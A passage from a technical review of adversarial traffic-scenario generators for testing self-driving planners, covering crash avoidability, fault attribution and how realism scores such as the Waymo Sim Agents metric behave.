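Many of the remaining failures come from clauses that are correctly written but wrong for the situation. The solver could not satisfy a road clause in 408 of the 543 invalid attempts that reached it. Typically, the draft required a vehicle crossing a junction to stay on the ego vehicle's road from the start, when the crossing vehicle was still on the side road. The checker can't catch this error because the clause breaks none of its rules, but an engineer reading the clause probably would.

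The pipeline covers a broader range of scenarios than the other systems. The US road safety agency NHTSA sorts crashes into 37 types by what happened just before them. Sixteen of these types involve another road user and can be expressed with the public data. The pipeline produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16, and those 11 types account for 46.9% of all crashes. One valid scenario per type is a low standard, though, and turning across traffic remained difficult even with hand-written specifications, with 13% of scenarios valid on nuScenes and 2% or less on CommonRoad.

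The adversary's path is also fixed once the solver finishes, so a planner that drives faster or slower than the seed from the start may never meet the hazard. SAFE-SIM and CCFM instead replan the adversary's path as the planner moves.

### Learning danger from examples

In all these systems, a person must define the hazard. The Conditional Flow-VAE built by Gong and colleagues at Waabi, a self-driving lorry company, instead learns it from recordings of real near misses and from simulated ones.

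The model contains a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compress a scenario into a short code for each vehicle and turn the codes back into driving. During training, one encoder sees the past and the future, so its code describes what actually happened. A second encoder sees only the past and learns to predict a plausible code. Training then has two stages:

1. The VAE learns from ordinary and dangerous scenarios together. The ordinary ones teach it how background traffic moves.
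2. The researchers freeze the VAE and train a flow on dangerous scenarios only. The flow learns to carry the code predicted from the past to the code of the dangerous future that followed.

To generate a scenario, the program encodes the past, runs the flow and decodes the result into steering and acceleration. The flow changes the codes of all the vehicles, so the user doesn't have to choose an adversary or a manoeuvre. In one example, the car ahead brakes hard on a motorway, and in another a neighbouring car cuts in. Gong and colleagues trained the VAE and the flow separately because the codes keep changing while the VAE is learning, and a flow trained at the same time would have to keep adjusting to them.

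Engineers can adjust the danger by stopping the flow partway, which gives a milder scenario, or by setting a label for the level of danger. Near misses occurred in 28.1% of scenarios with the label set to "nominal" and in 50.0% with the most dangerous setting. The label was useful only in combination with the flow. Adding it to the VAE alone reduced near misses from 22.9% to 16.7%.

Gong and colleagues define a near miss as a time-to-collision below three seconds without a crash. They treat crashes as errors because none of the real examples contains one. With their method, an average of 1.6% of the vehicles in a scene collided, compared with 7.0% for STRIVE. Their near-miss rate of 45.8% is not comparable to CCFM's crash rate of 46.4%, because CCFM aims to cause crashes.

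Mixing real and simulated examples worked much better than using either alone:

| Share of real examples when training the flow | Near misses |
|---|---|
| 0% | 39.5% |
| 20% | 45.8% |
| 40% | 58.3% |
| 60% | 58.3% |
| 100% | 35.4% |

The real scenarios are too few on their own, and the simulated ones, in which a scripted car cuts in or brakes, aren't realistic enough. An even mixture of the two works best, which is encouraging for developers with limited data.

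The test set has only about 100 real scenarios, so the lead over STRIVE (45.8% against 30.2%) amounts to about 15 scenes. The gap is probably not due to chance, but its true size is quite uncertain. All the test scenes also came from recordings that became dangerous, so the cars may already have been close together or approaching each other fast when the model took over. The near-miss rate could be considerably lower from ordinary starting points, which most developers have in large numbers.

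The time-to-collision measure considers only the vehicle directly ahead of the ego vehicle, so it ignores near misses with cars crossing from the side. The simulated examples also contain only cut-ins and hard braking. A model trained this way can make those manoeuvres more human-like than a formula would, but it has little basis for generating a driver who runs a red light. Gong and colleagues leave control over the manoeuvre to future work, so a developer who needs a red-light test still has to specify it.

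## Checking that the danger could have been avoided

Testers learn little about a planner from a crash that no driver could have avoided, so collision rate alone cannot rank test generators. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed about 410 simulated crashes each from STRIVE and from their own generator, CARS. By their main standard, a careful human driver would have avoided 362 of the CARS crashes but only 30 of STRIVE's. Many generators, including CCFM, don't separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones.

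### A cut-in eight metres ahead

Suppose a car cuts in 8 m ahead of the ego vehicle, which is travelling 10 m/s faster. The ego vehicle has to lose those 10 m/s before the gap runs out. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AuthSim*, give the usual formula for the braking this takes:

(closing speed)² / (2 × gap) = 10² / (2 × 8) = 6.25 m/s²

Hard braking on a dry road reaches about 8 m/s², so a driver who brakes instantly avoids the crash. After half a second's delay, only 3 m of the gap is left, and the driver would have to brake at 10² / (2 × 3) = 16.7 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can deliver. At 8 m/s², the driver must start braking within 0.175 seconds to avoid the crash, which is faster than people can react.

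If both cars are 2.0 m wide and the other car is already fully in the lane, swerving can only just avoid the collision. The ego vehicle has to move 2.0 m sideways within 0.8 seconds, which takes 0.71 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s². This assumes that the next lane is empty and the driver reacts instantly. After a half-second delay, the ego vehicle can move only 36 cm before contact, which is enough only if the other car has barely entered its path. Swerving becomes more useful at higher closing speeds, because the distance it needs grows in proportion to the speed, whereas braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, swerving needs 14 m and braking needs 25 m.

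Yang and colleagues build their generator, AuthSim, around such distances. Inside the *danger distance*, even instant full braking can't prevent a collision. Inside the longer *boundary distance*, the ego vehicle can avoid one only if it reacts faster than a set time. With 8 m/s² of braking, a half-second reaction and no acceleration before braking, the two distances in this example are 6.25 m and 11.25 m. AuthSim rewards adversaries for operating in the region between them, which includes the 8 m cut-in. A collision in this region is physically avoidable, but avoiding it may require a faster reaction than any human driver can manage.

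*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a cruder test that can classify almost every crash as avoidable. A crash counts as avoidable if, at any instant, the ego vehicle had 5 m of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. Read literally, this test makes the 8 m cut-in avoidable if the road was clear a few seconds earlier, before the ego vehicle had any reason to brake.

### STRIVE: find a crash, then find a way out

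*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE. Later methods adopted its two-stage test. STRIVE's traffic model is a variational autoencoder with a short code for each vehicle, as in the Waabi system. The decoded motion follows the bicycle model. The search for a crash starts from eight seconds of recorded traffic and keeps the first two seconds fixed.

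1. The program encodes the recorded futures of all the vehicles.
2. It decodes the current codes into paths and runs the planner against them.
3. It adjusts a stand-in code for the ego vehicle until the decoded path matches what the planner did. The planner may be a black box with no gradients, so the gradients pass through this stand-in.
4. It adjusts the other vehicles' codes to bring one of them into the ego vehicle, and returns to step 2.

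Nobody has to choose the adversary in advance. The objective in step 4 adds up squared distances to the ego vehicle over all vehicles i and times t, with weights

δ = exp(−distance) / (sum of exp(−distance) over all vehicles and times)

If one car's closest approach is 2 m and another's is 5 m, and other moments don't matter, the weights are 95% and 5%, so the search concentrates on the first car. Other terms keep the codes likely under the traffic model and close to the recording, but the program relaxes them for the probable adversary, here to 5% of their normal strength. Rempe and colleagues found this necessary because the training data contained no collisions, so a strict likelihood term tended to prevent them. A scenario with ten vehicles took six to seven minutes.

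In the second search, the program holds the other vehicles to their new paths and adjusts the ego vehicle's code until that vehicle avoids every collision while still driving plausibly. If the search fails, Rempe and colleagues discard the scenario.

The tests of STRIVE used nuScenes scenes that had been pre-selected as promising. A simple rule-based planner crashed in 27.4% of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2% of the originals, and the second search found an escape from 86.8% of those crashes. Roughly 24% of the scenes therefore yielded a usable crash. When the ego vehicle instead replayed its recorded path, it crashed in 43.7% of the altered scenes, and the search found an escape from 82.4% of those crashes. The search found escapes least often for crashes from behind.

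STRIVE's learned traffic model made its scenarios more often avoidable as well as more realistic. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a search that directly altered one adversary's acceleration and steering. Among scenes where both methods caused a crash, the crash could have been avoided in 83.5% of STRIVE's versions and 73.4% of the direct search's.

The escape search uses the adversary's future movements, which a real driver could not know, so it can find escapes that a driver might miss. Two seconds before the 8 m cut-in, the other car was 28 m ahead in the next lane. A driver who knew it would cut in could start braking then, at a gentle 1.8 m/s². The search can also miss escapes that exist, because it may get stuck before finding one and because it favours likely driving over emergency manoeuvres.

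### Keeping an escape open

STRIVE can take minutes to generate a scenario that it then discards. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a precaution that takes little compute. It guides the adversary toward a place the ego vehicle will reach slightly later, because aiming at the ego vehicle's current position often produced abrupt or unavoidable collisions. This leaves the ego vehicle some time to react, but the method does not check whether that time is enough.

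Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, put the check inside the generator. They estimate the ego vehicle's *largest feasible region*, the set of situations from which some way of driving avoids a collision. The definition uses a value function:

V(s) = the minimum, over all ways of driving the ego vehicle from s, of the largest future value of h

Here h is negative while the vehicles are a safe distance apart and positive when they are too close. If V is zero or less, at least one available response avoids a violation; otherwise, none does. Chen and colleagues train a network to estimate V from recorded runs and reward the adversary for attacking only while V stays at or below zero.

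In one simulated town, FREA's adversary hit a capable rule-based driver in 5.0% of runs, compared with 37.5% for an adversary trained without this limit. But FREA's "infeasible ratio", which measures how often the ego vehicle was in a state where a crash was supposedly unavoidable, was 31.1%. If crashes had really been unavoidable in those states, there should have been far more of them. The safety margin in h explains part of the gap, but the estimate of which states are infeasible is probably also too pessimistic. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated region is unstable and that their adversaries tend to break traffic rules.

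*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same limit to a model that generates traffic one *token* at a time, much as a language model generates text. Each token combines an acceleration and a turning rate, each rounded to one of 63 values, so there are 3,969 possible tokens. SaFeR chooses the adversary's next token twice a second.

1. The traffic model gives every token a probability, and the program keeps the 20 most likely.
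2. For each of these, the program computes where the adversary would be next and estimates V there.
3. If V is zero or less, the token's score is the distance between the adversary and the ego vehicle. If V is positive, the score is V + 50.
4. The adversary takes the token with the lowest score.

Suppose one token brings the adversary within 4 m of the ego vehicle but has V = 3, and another brings it within 6 m with V = −0.8. Their scores are 53 and 6, so the adversary takes the second token, which has the lower score, and the ego vehicle can still escape.

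Cui and colleagues estimated V from 300,000 simulated interactions. Training weights safer-than-expected outcomes four times as heavily as worse ones, so the estimate leans towards the best response in the data. The estimate cannot include escapes that none of the recorded planners tried. SaFeR's h measures only the distance between the ego vehicle and the adversary, so avoiding the adversary by hitting a third car would count as an escape.

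SaFeR was tested on 1,000 Waymo scenarios in two stages. In the first, the ego vehicle replayed its recorded path, to show whether the adversary was dangerous. In the second, a learned planner, DiffusionPlanner, drove the ego vehicle, to show whether the danger was avoidable.

| Generator | Collision with the recorded path | Solved by DiffusionPlanner |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| SaFeR without the feasibility limit | 82.7% | 52.7% |
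| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |

ADV-BMT had the highest collision rate, but DiffusionPlanner avoided a collision in only a third of its scenarios. The feasibility limit lowered SaFeR's collision rate by about seven percentage points and raised its solution rate by 34 points. SaFeR again had the highest solution rate on nuPlan, at 80.1%.

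A high solution rate means little without a high collision rate, because harmless scenarios are easy to solve. When SaFeR could choose from only the ten most likely tokens, its solution rate rose to 90.1% but its collision rate fell to 20.3%. On the Waymo data, SaFeR still leads when only scenarios that were both dangerous and solved are counted. Even if harmless runs count as solved, at least 62.6% of its scenarios must have met both conditions, because its collision and solution rates add up to 162.6%. The share for any rival is at most 54.9%.

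Using DiffusionPlanner to judge whether a scenario is solvable is a more serious weakness. DiffusionPlanner drove the ego vehicle in a third of the runs from which SaFeR learned V, so SaFeR was partly trained to leave openings that this planner can use. Any planner is also a poor measure of solvability, because a crash may mean that the scenario is impossible or that the planner has a weakness the test should find.

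### Deciding whose fault a crash was

Many benchmarks, including ReactSim-Bench, assign fault from the geometry of the impact. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) follows nuPlan's rules, under which the ego vehicle is at fault if it drives into a stationary vehicle or one ahead of it. In a side impact, it is at fault only if it was changing lanes, meaning it overlapped at least two lanes and was drifting sideways. It is also at fault for any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist.

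These rules are quick to apply, but they give the wrong answer for the 8 m cut-in. Under them, the ego vehicle is at fault because it hits the car ahead, even if no human could have stopped in time.

Another approach is to compare the vehicle's response with a good driver's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a proposal by Koopman under which an automated vehicle would not be liable if it handled the risk as a reasonable, attentive human would. The review's objection is that it is unclear how anyone would evaluate this in practice.

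Xiao and colleagues replay the crash to check whether it could have been avoided. They keep the adversary's path fixed and let a reference driver control the ego vehicle's speed. If the reference driver doesn't crash, they attribute the original crash to the driving software. Their main reference driver, a model from UN Regulation R157, waits 0.75 seconds and then brakes gradually harder, up to 6 m/s². It would need a gap of about 18 m to avoid a crash in the example cut-in, so a crash in the 8 m version would not be attributed to the planner.

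A crash is attributed to the planner if the reference driver would have avoided it, regardless of who broke a traffic rule. For example, if a car runs a red light and the reference driver would have stopped for it, the crash is attributed to the planner, although a court would probably blame the other driver.

| Generator | Avoidable under the R157 model | Under a Japanese reference model | Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety |
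|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| SAFE-SIM | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |

The last column uses a formal set of safe distances. All three references would have avoided 73.8% of the CARS crashes, and none of them would have avoided another 2.2%. SAFE-SIM's figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 29 crashes, 13 of them avoidable.

CARS re-selects its adversary during the run and uses reinforcement learning to train it to approach steadily before impact. Xiao and colleagues describe the objective as attribution-aware, but their published reward has no term for attribution, and the replay only classifies crashes afterwards. The high rate of avoidable crashes must therefore come from the way the adversary approaches, and a generator that rewarded avoidability might raise it further.

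Xiao and colleagues argue that 88.7% is a lower bound on the share of avoidable crashes, because the reference driver only brakes and a real driver could also steer. The lack of steering may explain part of the drop to 57.5% on German roundabouts. But their replay subtracts the reference driver's braking from the speed the planner drove. If the planner was already braking at 4 m/s² and the reference driver adds 6 m/s², the replayed car slows at 10 m/s², more than ordinary tyres allow. Some unavoidable crashes could then be counted as avoidable, and 88.7% would no longer be a lower bound. The replay can also err in the other direction, because the R157 model, as printed, brakes only if the other car is moving sideways towards the ego vehicle. It would not respond to a car that brakes hard straight ahead.

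Attributing a crash is harder when several cars act together. CARS uses one adversary at a time. *KG-ASG* (2026) allows several, but makes one the primary adversary and gives the others supporting roles, such as blocking an escape. The roles show which car was meant to cause the crash, but not whether the ego vehicle could have avoided it.

### Avoidable by whom?

STRIVE's own search found an escape from more than 80% of its crashes, while Xiao and colleagues judged 7.3% avoidable. The planners and scenes differed, but so did the imagined driver. The 8 m cut-in shows how much this matters:

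| Driver | Starts braking | Braking needed | Avoids the crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, with foresight | 2 s before the cut-in | 1.8 m/s² | Yes |
| Ideal, without foresight | At the cut-in | 6.25 m/s² | Yes |
| A fast planner | 0.1 s after | 7.1 m/s² | Just |
| Competent human (R157) | 0.75 s after | 100 m/s² | No |

A scenario should be thrown out as impossible if even an ideal driver could not avoid the danger, because no change to the planner's response would help.

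Regulators use the human standard. A draft UN regulation of January 2026 requires automated driving "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. That June, UN News (2026) described the same requirement in the new global rules. This standard can be too lenient for a developer, however, because the fast planner in the table would not be faulted for a crash it could have avoided.

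There is also no agreed model of a competent human driver. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) used 11,701 recorded cut-ins instead of a formula. They call a cut-in high-risk if it requires braking as hard as the hardest 1% in the recordings, and infeasible if it requires harder braking than any recorded driver used. But most of those drivers did not need to brake as hard as they could, so some "infeasible" cases may be within human ability. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compares a more detailed driver model with human responses to a vehicle ahead, an oncoming car that enters the lane and a car that turns into the driver's path. Researchers might eventually use a model of this kind to judge conflicts that a braking-only reference handles badly.

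An ideal driver may be able to avoid a crash that the planner under test cannot. Rempe and colleagues tested their rule-based planner with every combination in a grid of settings. Because it could not change lanes, it crashed with every combination in most of the head-on crashes and crashes from behind. An ideal driver could have avoided many of these, but tuning would not have helped this planner, which needed a new capability. Pal and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in learned planners, which often braked when they should have moved out of the way. A check based on a reference driver that can only brake would count some of those failures as unavoidable.

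### What gets lost when unavoidable crashes are excluded

Unavoidable crashes can help evaluate a planner because planners differ in how hard they hit, so Rempe and colleagues go too far in considering such crashes uninformative. In the 8 m cut-in, a planner that brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second still crashes, but at a closing speed of 7.2 m/s instead of 10, which nearly halves the energy of the impact. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) notes that the change in a vehicle's speed during a crash is a well-established predictor of injury. For side impacts, *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) adds the point of impact and whether the other vehicle is a car or a bicycle. A test set without unavoidable crashes would miss much of the difference in crash severity between planners.

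Unavoidable crashes could instead be kept and scored separately. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into real camera images, between half a second and two seconds ahead of the ego vehicle, and tested six driving models. They measured how often each model avoided a collision and, if it didn't, how much it had slowed down. With a standing pedestrian half a second ahead, seeing the pedestrian improved the safety score of one model, Alpamayo 1.5, by only 0.2 percentage points on one dataset. But in the remaining collisions, it hit the pedestrian 4.1 km/h more slowly on average, a difference that a collision rate would not measure.

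Excluding scenes in which even braking at 8 m/s² would have failed barely changed how much the planners' safety scores improved. Their main problem was that they reacted weakly even when they had room. Whether to exclude such scenes hardly matters yet for planners this poor, but it will matter more for good planners, whose few remaining crashes are more likely to be unavoidable.

A crash that was unavoidable from the moment of the cut-in may have been avoidable a few seconds earlier. Suppose the ego vehicle in the example was overtaking a slow queue, and a careful driver would have passed the queue at a closing speed of 5 m/s instead of 10. After the same half-second delay, that driver would have 5.5 m left and need only 2.3 m/s² of braking. Liu and colleagues count such foresight, including staying out of other drivers' blind spots, as part of safe behaviour. Xiao and colleagues' replay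 does not test for it, because the reference driver keeps the planner's speed until it starts to brake. Crashes that happen because the planner drives too fast can therefore be counted as unavoidable.

Letting the reference driver take over at the start of the scenario would address this, but it requires a model of how careful people approach a hazard that may never appear, and a braking formula doesn't provide one. The adversary's fixed path also becomes a problem, because a slower reference driver reaches the queue later. The adversary may then pull out well ahead of it, and the crash would look avoidable only because the timing had changed.

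## Measuring how realistic the generated traffic is

A generated crash is a poor test if no real driver would have caused it, even if a good driver could have avoided it. Realism is harder to check than validity because there is no rule to test against, only recordings of what people did. The common measures count infractions, compare paths or distributions, or compute probabilities, and obviously unrealistic traffic can score well on any of them.

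### Infraction rates and distance from the recording

Infraction rates are the easiest measure for unrealistic traffic to score well on. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* notes that a simulator in which nobody moves has a collision rate of zero. Agents can also stall unintentionally. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) trains agents whose driving style a user can adjust. An early version responded to the speed setting six times as strongly as the final one, but mainly because 76% of the adjusted agents had practically stopped.

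The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between a car's simulated and recorded positions over all time steps. It counts any difference from the recording as error, even though the driver could reasonably have done something else. On the earlier road with two equally popular lanes, 3.5 m apart, a simulated car that picks a lane at random is either 0 or 3.5 m from the recorded car, so its average error is 1.75 m. A car that drives along the centre line has the same average error, even though nobody drives there.

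A measure called minADE distinguishes the two by scoring only the rollout closest to the recording. With 32 rollouts, the car that picks a lane will almost certainly match the recording at least once, and the car on the centre line never will. But the other 31 rollouts could all leave the road without affecting the score.

### Probability under a traffic model

A trained traffic model can assign a probability to a generated scenario, and a high probability seems to indicate realism. Suppose 60% of drivers at a junction turn left and 40% turn right, and the model has learned this exactly. The average log-probability of real traffic is then

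0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.67

Log-likelihood favours the most common behaviour. If the scoring model gives a left turn a probability of 0.6, a generator that produces only left turns scores ln 0.6 = −0.51, which is better than real traffic scores. The scoring model also gives a low probability to plausible manoeuvres that were missing from its training data.

An evaluator can also reverse the calculation and measure how probable the recordings are under the generator. The generator that always turns left then fails completely, because it gives the 40% of drivers who turn right a probability of zero. This version penalizes invalid scenes only lightly, since a generator can produce 23% invalid scenes and lose only 0.26 in log-probability per scene, as calculated earlier. Many generators also produce samples but can't compute the probability of a given recording, so an evaluator has to estimate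 it from the samples.

### Distances between distributions

Another approach ignores individual paths and compares how often each speed or acceleration occurs. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest amount of work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share moved times the distance it moves. Here is an example with three values of acceleration:

| Acceleration | Real traffic | Generated traffic |
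|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1 m/s² | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 m/s² | 0.1 | 0.2 |

To turn the real distribution into the generated one, move 0.2 from 0 to 1 m/s² and then 0.1 from 1 to 2 m/s². The distance is

0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3 m/s²

The *Jensen–Shannon distance* is also common, but it compares only the share of values in each bin. If all real cars hold a steady speed and 10% of generated ones accelerate, the Jensen–Shannon distance is the same whether they accelerate at 2 or at 20 m/s². The Wasserstein distance is 0.2 in the first case and 2 in the second.

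*AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) measures realism on nuPlan using Wasserstein distances for jerk and for the size of the acceleration along and across the direction of travel. In its results, OMEGA, which corrects the Nexus generator's scenes so that more of them are valid, was slightly further from recorded driving than Nexus (0.348 against 0.318), which shows why realism needs to be measured separately from validity.

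Distributions do not show when or why something happened. A driver who brakes at 4 m/s² for a red light and a driver who brakes equally hard on an empty road contribute equally to the distribution of accelerations. This may be why *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* found that Wasserstein distances over a whole dataset had limited sensitivity.

Jerk has an additional problem, because it comes from differencing positions three times. If each position is off by a random 1 cm and the recording has ten frames per second, the error in the jerk is typically

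0.01 × √20 / 0.1³ ≈ 45 m/s³

which swamps anything a driver does. With two frames per second, the same 1 cm produces an error of only 0.36 m/s³. A jerk distance can therefore say more about the cameras and the smoothing than about the drivers.

### One absurd adversary among twenty vehicles

Most realism scores pool all the vehicles in a scene. Suppose nineteen of twenty vehicles match the real distribution in the table exactly, and the twentieth, the adversary, accelerates at a constant 6.4 m/s². Starting from rest, it would reach 184 km/h after 8 seconds. The average acceleration in real traffic is 0.4 m/s², so the adversary's own distance from it is 6.0 m/s². Since the adversary contributes only a twentieth of the data, the pooled distance is

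6.0 / 20 = 0.3 m/s²

This is the same score as in the table, where every driver was only slightly restless. Adding more well-behaved traffic would lower the score further.

A published comparison has the same ambiguity. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues steered one agent towards the ego vehicle and hit it in 41.8% of runs, but AutoWorld's realism distance was 0.274, almost the same as the 0.266 in ordinary traffic. The adversary may have driven like a person, or the other vehicles may have diluted its effect on the measure. The measure can respond to this steering, since the distance for Nexus rose from 0.318 to 0.437, but reporting the adversary separately would have shown which explanation was right.

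Even a realistic dangerous driver differs from the average driver, so the best comparison for the separate score is with people who caused near misses. Recordings of near misses are scarce, and Gong and colleagues' test set of about 100 real safety-critical scenarios is one of the few examples.

### How the Sim Agents Challenge works

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge began in March 2023 as the first public competition for traffic simulators, and its score has become the usual measure of realism. The evaluation works as follows:

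1. The entrant's model receives a map and about one second of recorded traffic with up to 128 agents. It generates 32 rollouts of 8 seconds, at ten frames per second.
2. For each scored agent and each feature, such as speed, the evaluator collects the values from all the rollouts. That makes 32 × 80 = 2,560 values, which it sorts into a histogram.
3. For each of the 80 recorded values, the evaluator looks up the share of simulated values in the same bin. The geometric mean of these shares is the agent's score for that feature.
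4. The evaluator takes a weighted average over the features and then averages over the scenarios:

M = average over scenarios of Σ wⱼmⱼ

where mⱼ is the score for feature j and the weights wⱼ add up to 1.

The current version of Waymo's *Sim Agents* lists ten features. The four motion features are linear speed, linear acceleration, angular speed and angular acceleration. The three interaction features are collisions, distance to the nearest object and time-to-collision. The three map features are leaving the road, distance to the road edge and, since 2025, running red lights. Collisions and off-road driving count once per rollout, however long they last.

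Even a perfect copy of the recording doesn't score 1. Suppose a car stands still for 4 seconds and then drives at a constant 10 m/s for another 4. If all 32 rollouts reproduce this exactly, half of the simulated speeds are 0 and half are 10 m/s, so each recorded speed has a share of 0.5 and the speed score is 0.5. In the 2023 results, recordings scored against themselves got 0.561 for speed and 0.722 overall.

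Some features hardly distinguish good simulators from useless ones. In 2023, an entry that placed every agent at random positions scored 0.734 for time-to-collision, while the recordings scored 0.881. The overall score distinguishes them much better. The random entry got 0.155, and an entry in which every car kept its initial speed and heading got 0.287.

The method rewards variety, which measuring displacement does not. In the organisers' test, 32 different rollouts from one motion-prediction model scored 11% higher than 32 copies of that model's most likely rollout.

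### What the score overlooks

Collisions and off-road driving, both yes-or-no measures, had double weight in 2023. They now make up half the score, at 25% each, and the four motion features together make up 20%, according to Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*.

Cornelisse tested the consequences on recordings without collisions or off-road driving, which scored 0.820 against themselves. Adding one collision to each of the 32 rollouts reduced this to 0.57, as expected from losing a feature with a 25% weight. Adding a collision at every moment of a single rollout hardly changed the score. The evaluator also ignores the order of events, so a car that accelerates hard at the start of a rollout can score the same as one that accelerates hard at the end.

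Errors in the recordings also affect the scores. In 5,000 scenarios, Cornelisse found an apparent collision in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and off-road driving in 16.3%. Most of the collisions are probably labelling errors, since the recordings are of ordinary driving. Cornelisse then set every collision and off-road flag for the recorded trajectories to zero, to imitate a driver who drives like a human but makes no mistakes. This driver scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

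The result is less serious for a traffic simulator than for a driving policy, because people do make mistakes and a simulator that left them out would produce the false passes described earlier. But many of the apparent mistakes in the data are labeling errors, so a model scores higher by learning where the labels tend to be wrong.

A higher realism score does not guarantee better driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755, while agents that had mainly practised against each other scored 0.725. But the model trained on human driving collided more often and completed fewer of its drives.

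The official score also covers only selected agents. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) points this out and adds Jensen–Shannon distances and rates of abnormal events for every moving agent in the scene to its evaluation.

### The latest standings

Waymo's *Challenges* announces no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboard remains open. The table below combines two comparisons published in 2026, both using the 2025 scoring. Lu and colleagues provide the figures for the constant-velocity baseline, the diffusion models SceneDiffuser and VBD, and the recordings. The rest come from Pourkeshavarz and colleagues. *RLFTSim* (2026), one of the entries, fine-tunes a simulator with the challenge score as the reward.

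| Method | Overall score | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.3985 | 7.51 m |
| SceneDiffuser | 0.7030 | 1.77 m |
| VBD | 0.7200 | 1.47 m |
| LLM2AD | 0.7779 | 1.28 m |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 | 1.32 m |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 | 1.33 m |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 1.29 m |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 | 1.42 m |
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 | 1.31 m |
| Recorded driving | 0.8330 | 0 m |

The top five scores are within 0.0013 of each other, so their order means very little. SMART-R1 has 0.7858 in one paper and 0.7855 in the other, a larger gap than between first and second place. AutoWorld scored 0.7746 on a different Waymo split, chosen for its interactions. LLM2AD came closest to the recorded paths but is clearly behind the leaders overall, another sign that displacement and realism are different.

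The two diffusion models are well behind the leading models in realism, although most of the hazard generators in earlier sections also use diffusion. Many of the leading models generate traffic one token at a time, as SaFeR does. These models are harder to steer towards a hazard because guidance relies on repeatedly adjusting a partly generated sample. An engineer may therefore have to choose between the most realistic simulator and the most controllable one, although AutoWorld, which uses diffusion and accepts guidance, suggests that the gap is closing.

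### Why a deliberate hazard lowers the score

The recordings contain very few dangerous events, so traffic from a generator that creates them on purpose will differ from the recordings. If an adversary hits the ego vehicle in all 32 rollouts and the recorded cars didn't touch, both cars lose nearly all of their score on the collision feature. Cornelisse's test gives a rough idea of how large the loss is. Its score of 0.57 is closer to the 0.454 of a random policy on the same data than to the 0.820 of the recordings. A near miss lowers the score less, but it still reduces the scores for time-to-collision and distance to the nearest object.

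The scoring even discourages hazards that occur at their natural frequency. Suppose a car hits something in 10% of recordings that all begin alike. A simulator that reproduces this gives the recorded outcome a probability of 0.9 in nine cases out of ten and 0.1 in the tenth. Its average collision score is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A simulator in which the car never hits anything scores about 0.90 on average because the evaluator averages likelihoods over scenarios. Averaging log-likelihoods would favour the accurate simulator, because it heavily penalises assigning zero probability to a collision that really happened.

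*Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) describes a related problem. Its measures include the number of vehicles that enter a scene, and under likelihood scoring, simulations in which none entered scored best. The paper therefore compares the distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead.

Several teams in the 2023 competition added steps that removed collisions from their rollouts. The organisers note that this excludes rare events that happen in real traffic, such as collisions caused by distracted drivers. It can also make a planner look safer than it is, because some of the removed collisions may have been the ego vehicle's fault. The organisers suggest adding more close calls to the evaluation data, either by searching real driving for them or by generating difficult starting positions.

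Until someone does, the score is best used on the generator before any hazard objective is enabled. It can then be used to check whether the background traffic is realistic, but the adversary needs a separate test.

Another limitation for safety testing is that entrants control the ego vehicle as well as the traffic. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) addresses this by rerunning each scenario with the ego vehicle on its recorded path. If the score drops noticeably, the traffic model apparently depended on controlling the ego vehicle too, and it may perform poorly with an unfamiliar planner.

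### NeuralNDE and the comparison with crash records

*Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) set a more demanding standard, that simulated traffic should crash as often as real traffic and in the same ways. Its simulator, NeuralNDE, learned from recorded trajectories how vehicles move together. Small errors make such a model crash far too often, so NeuralNDE has two added components. A "conflict critic" detects impending collisions and lets a small share of them happen. A "safety mapping network" replaces the movements that would cause the rest with similar but safe ones.

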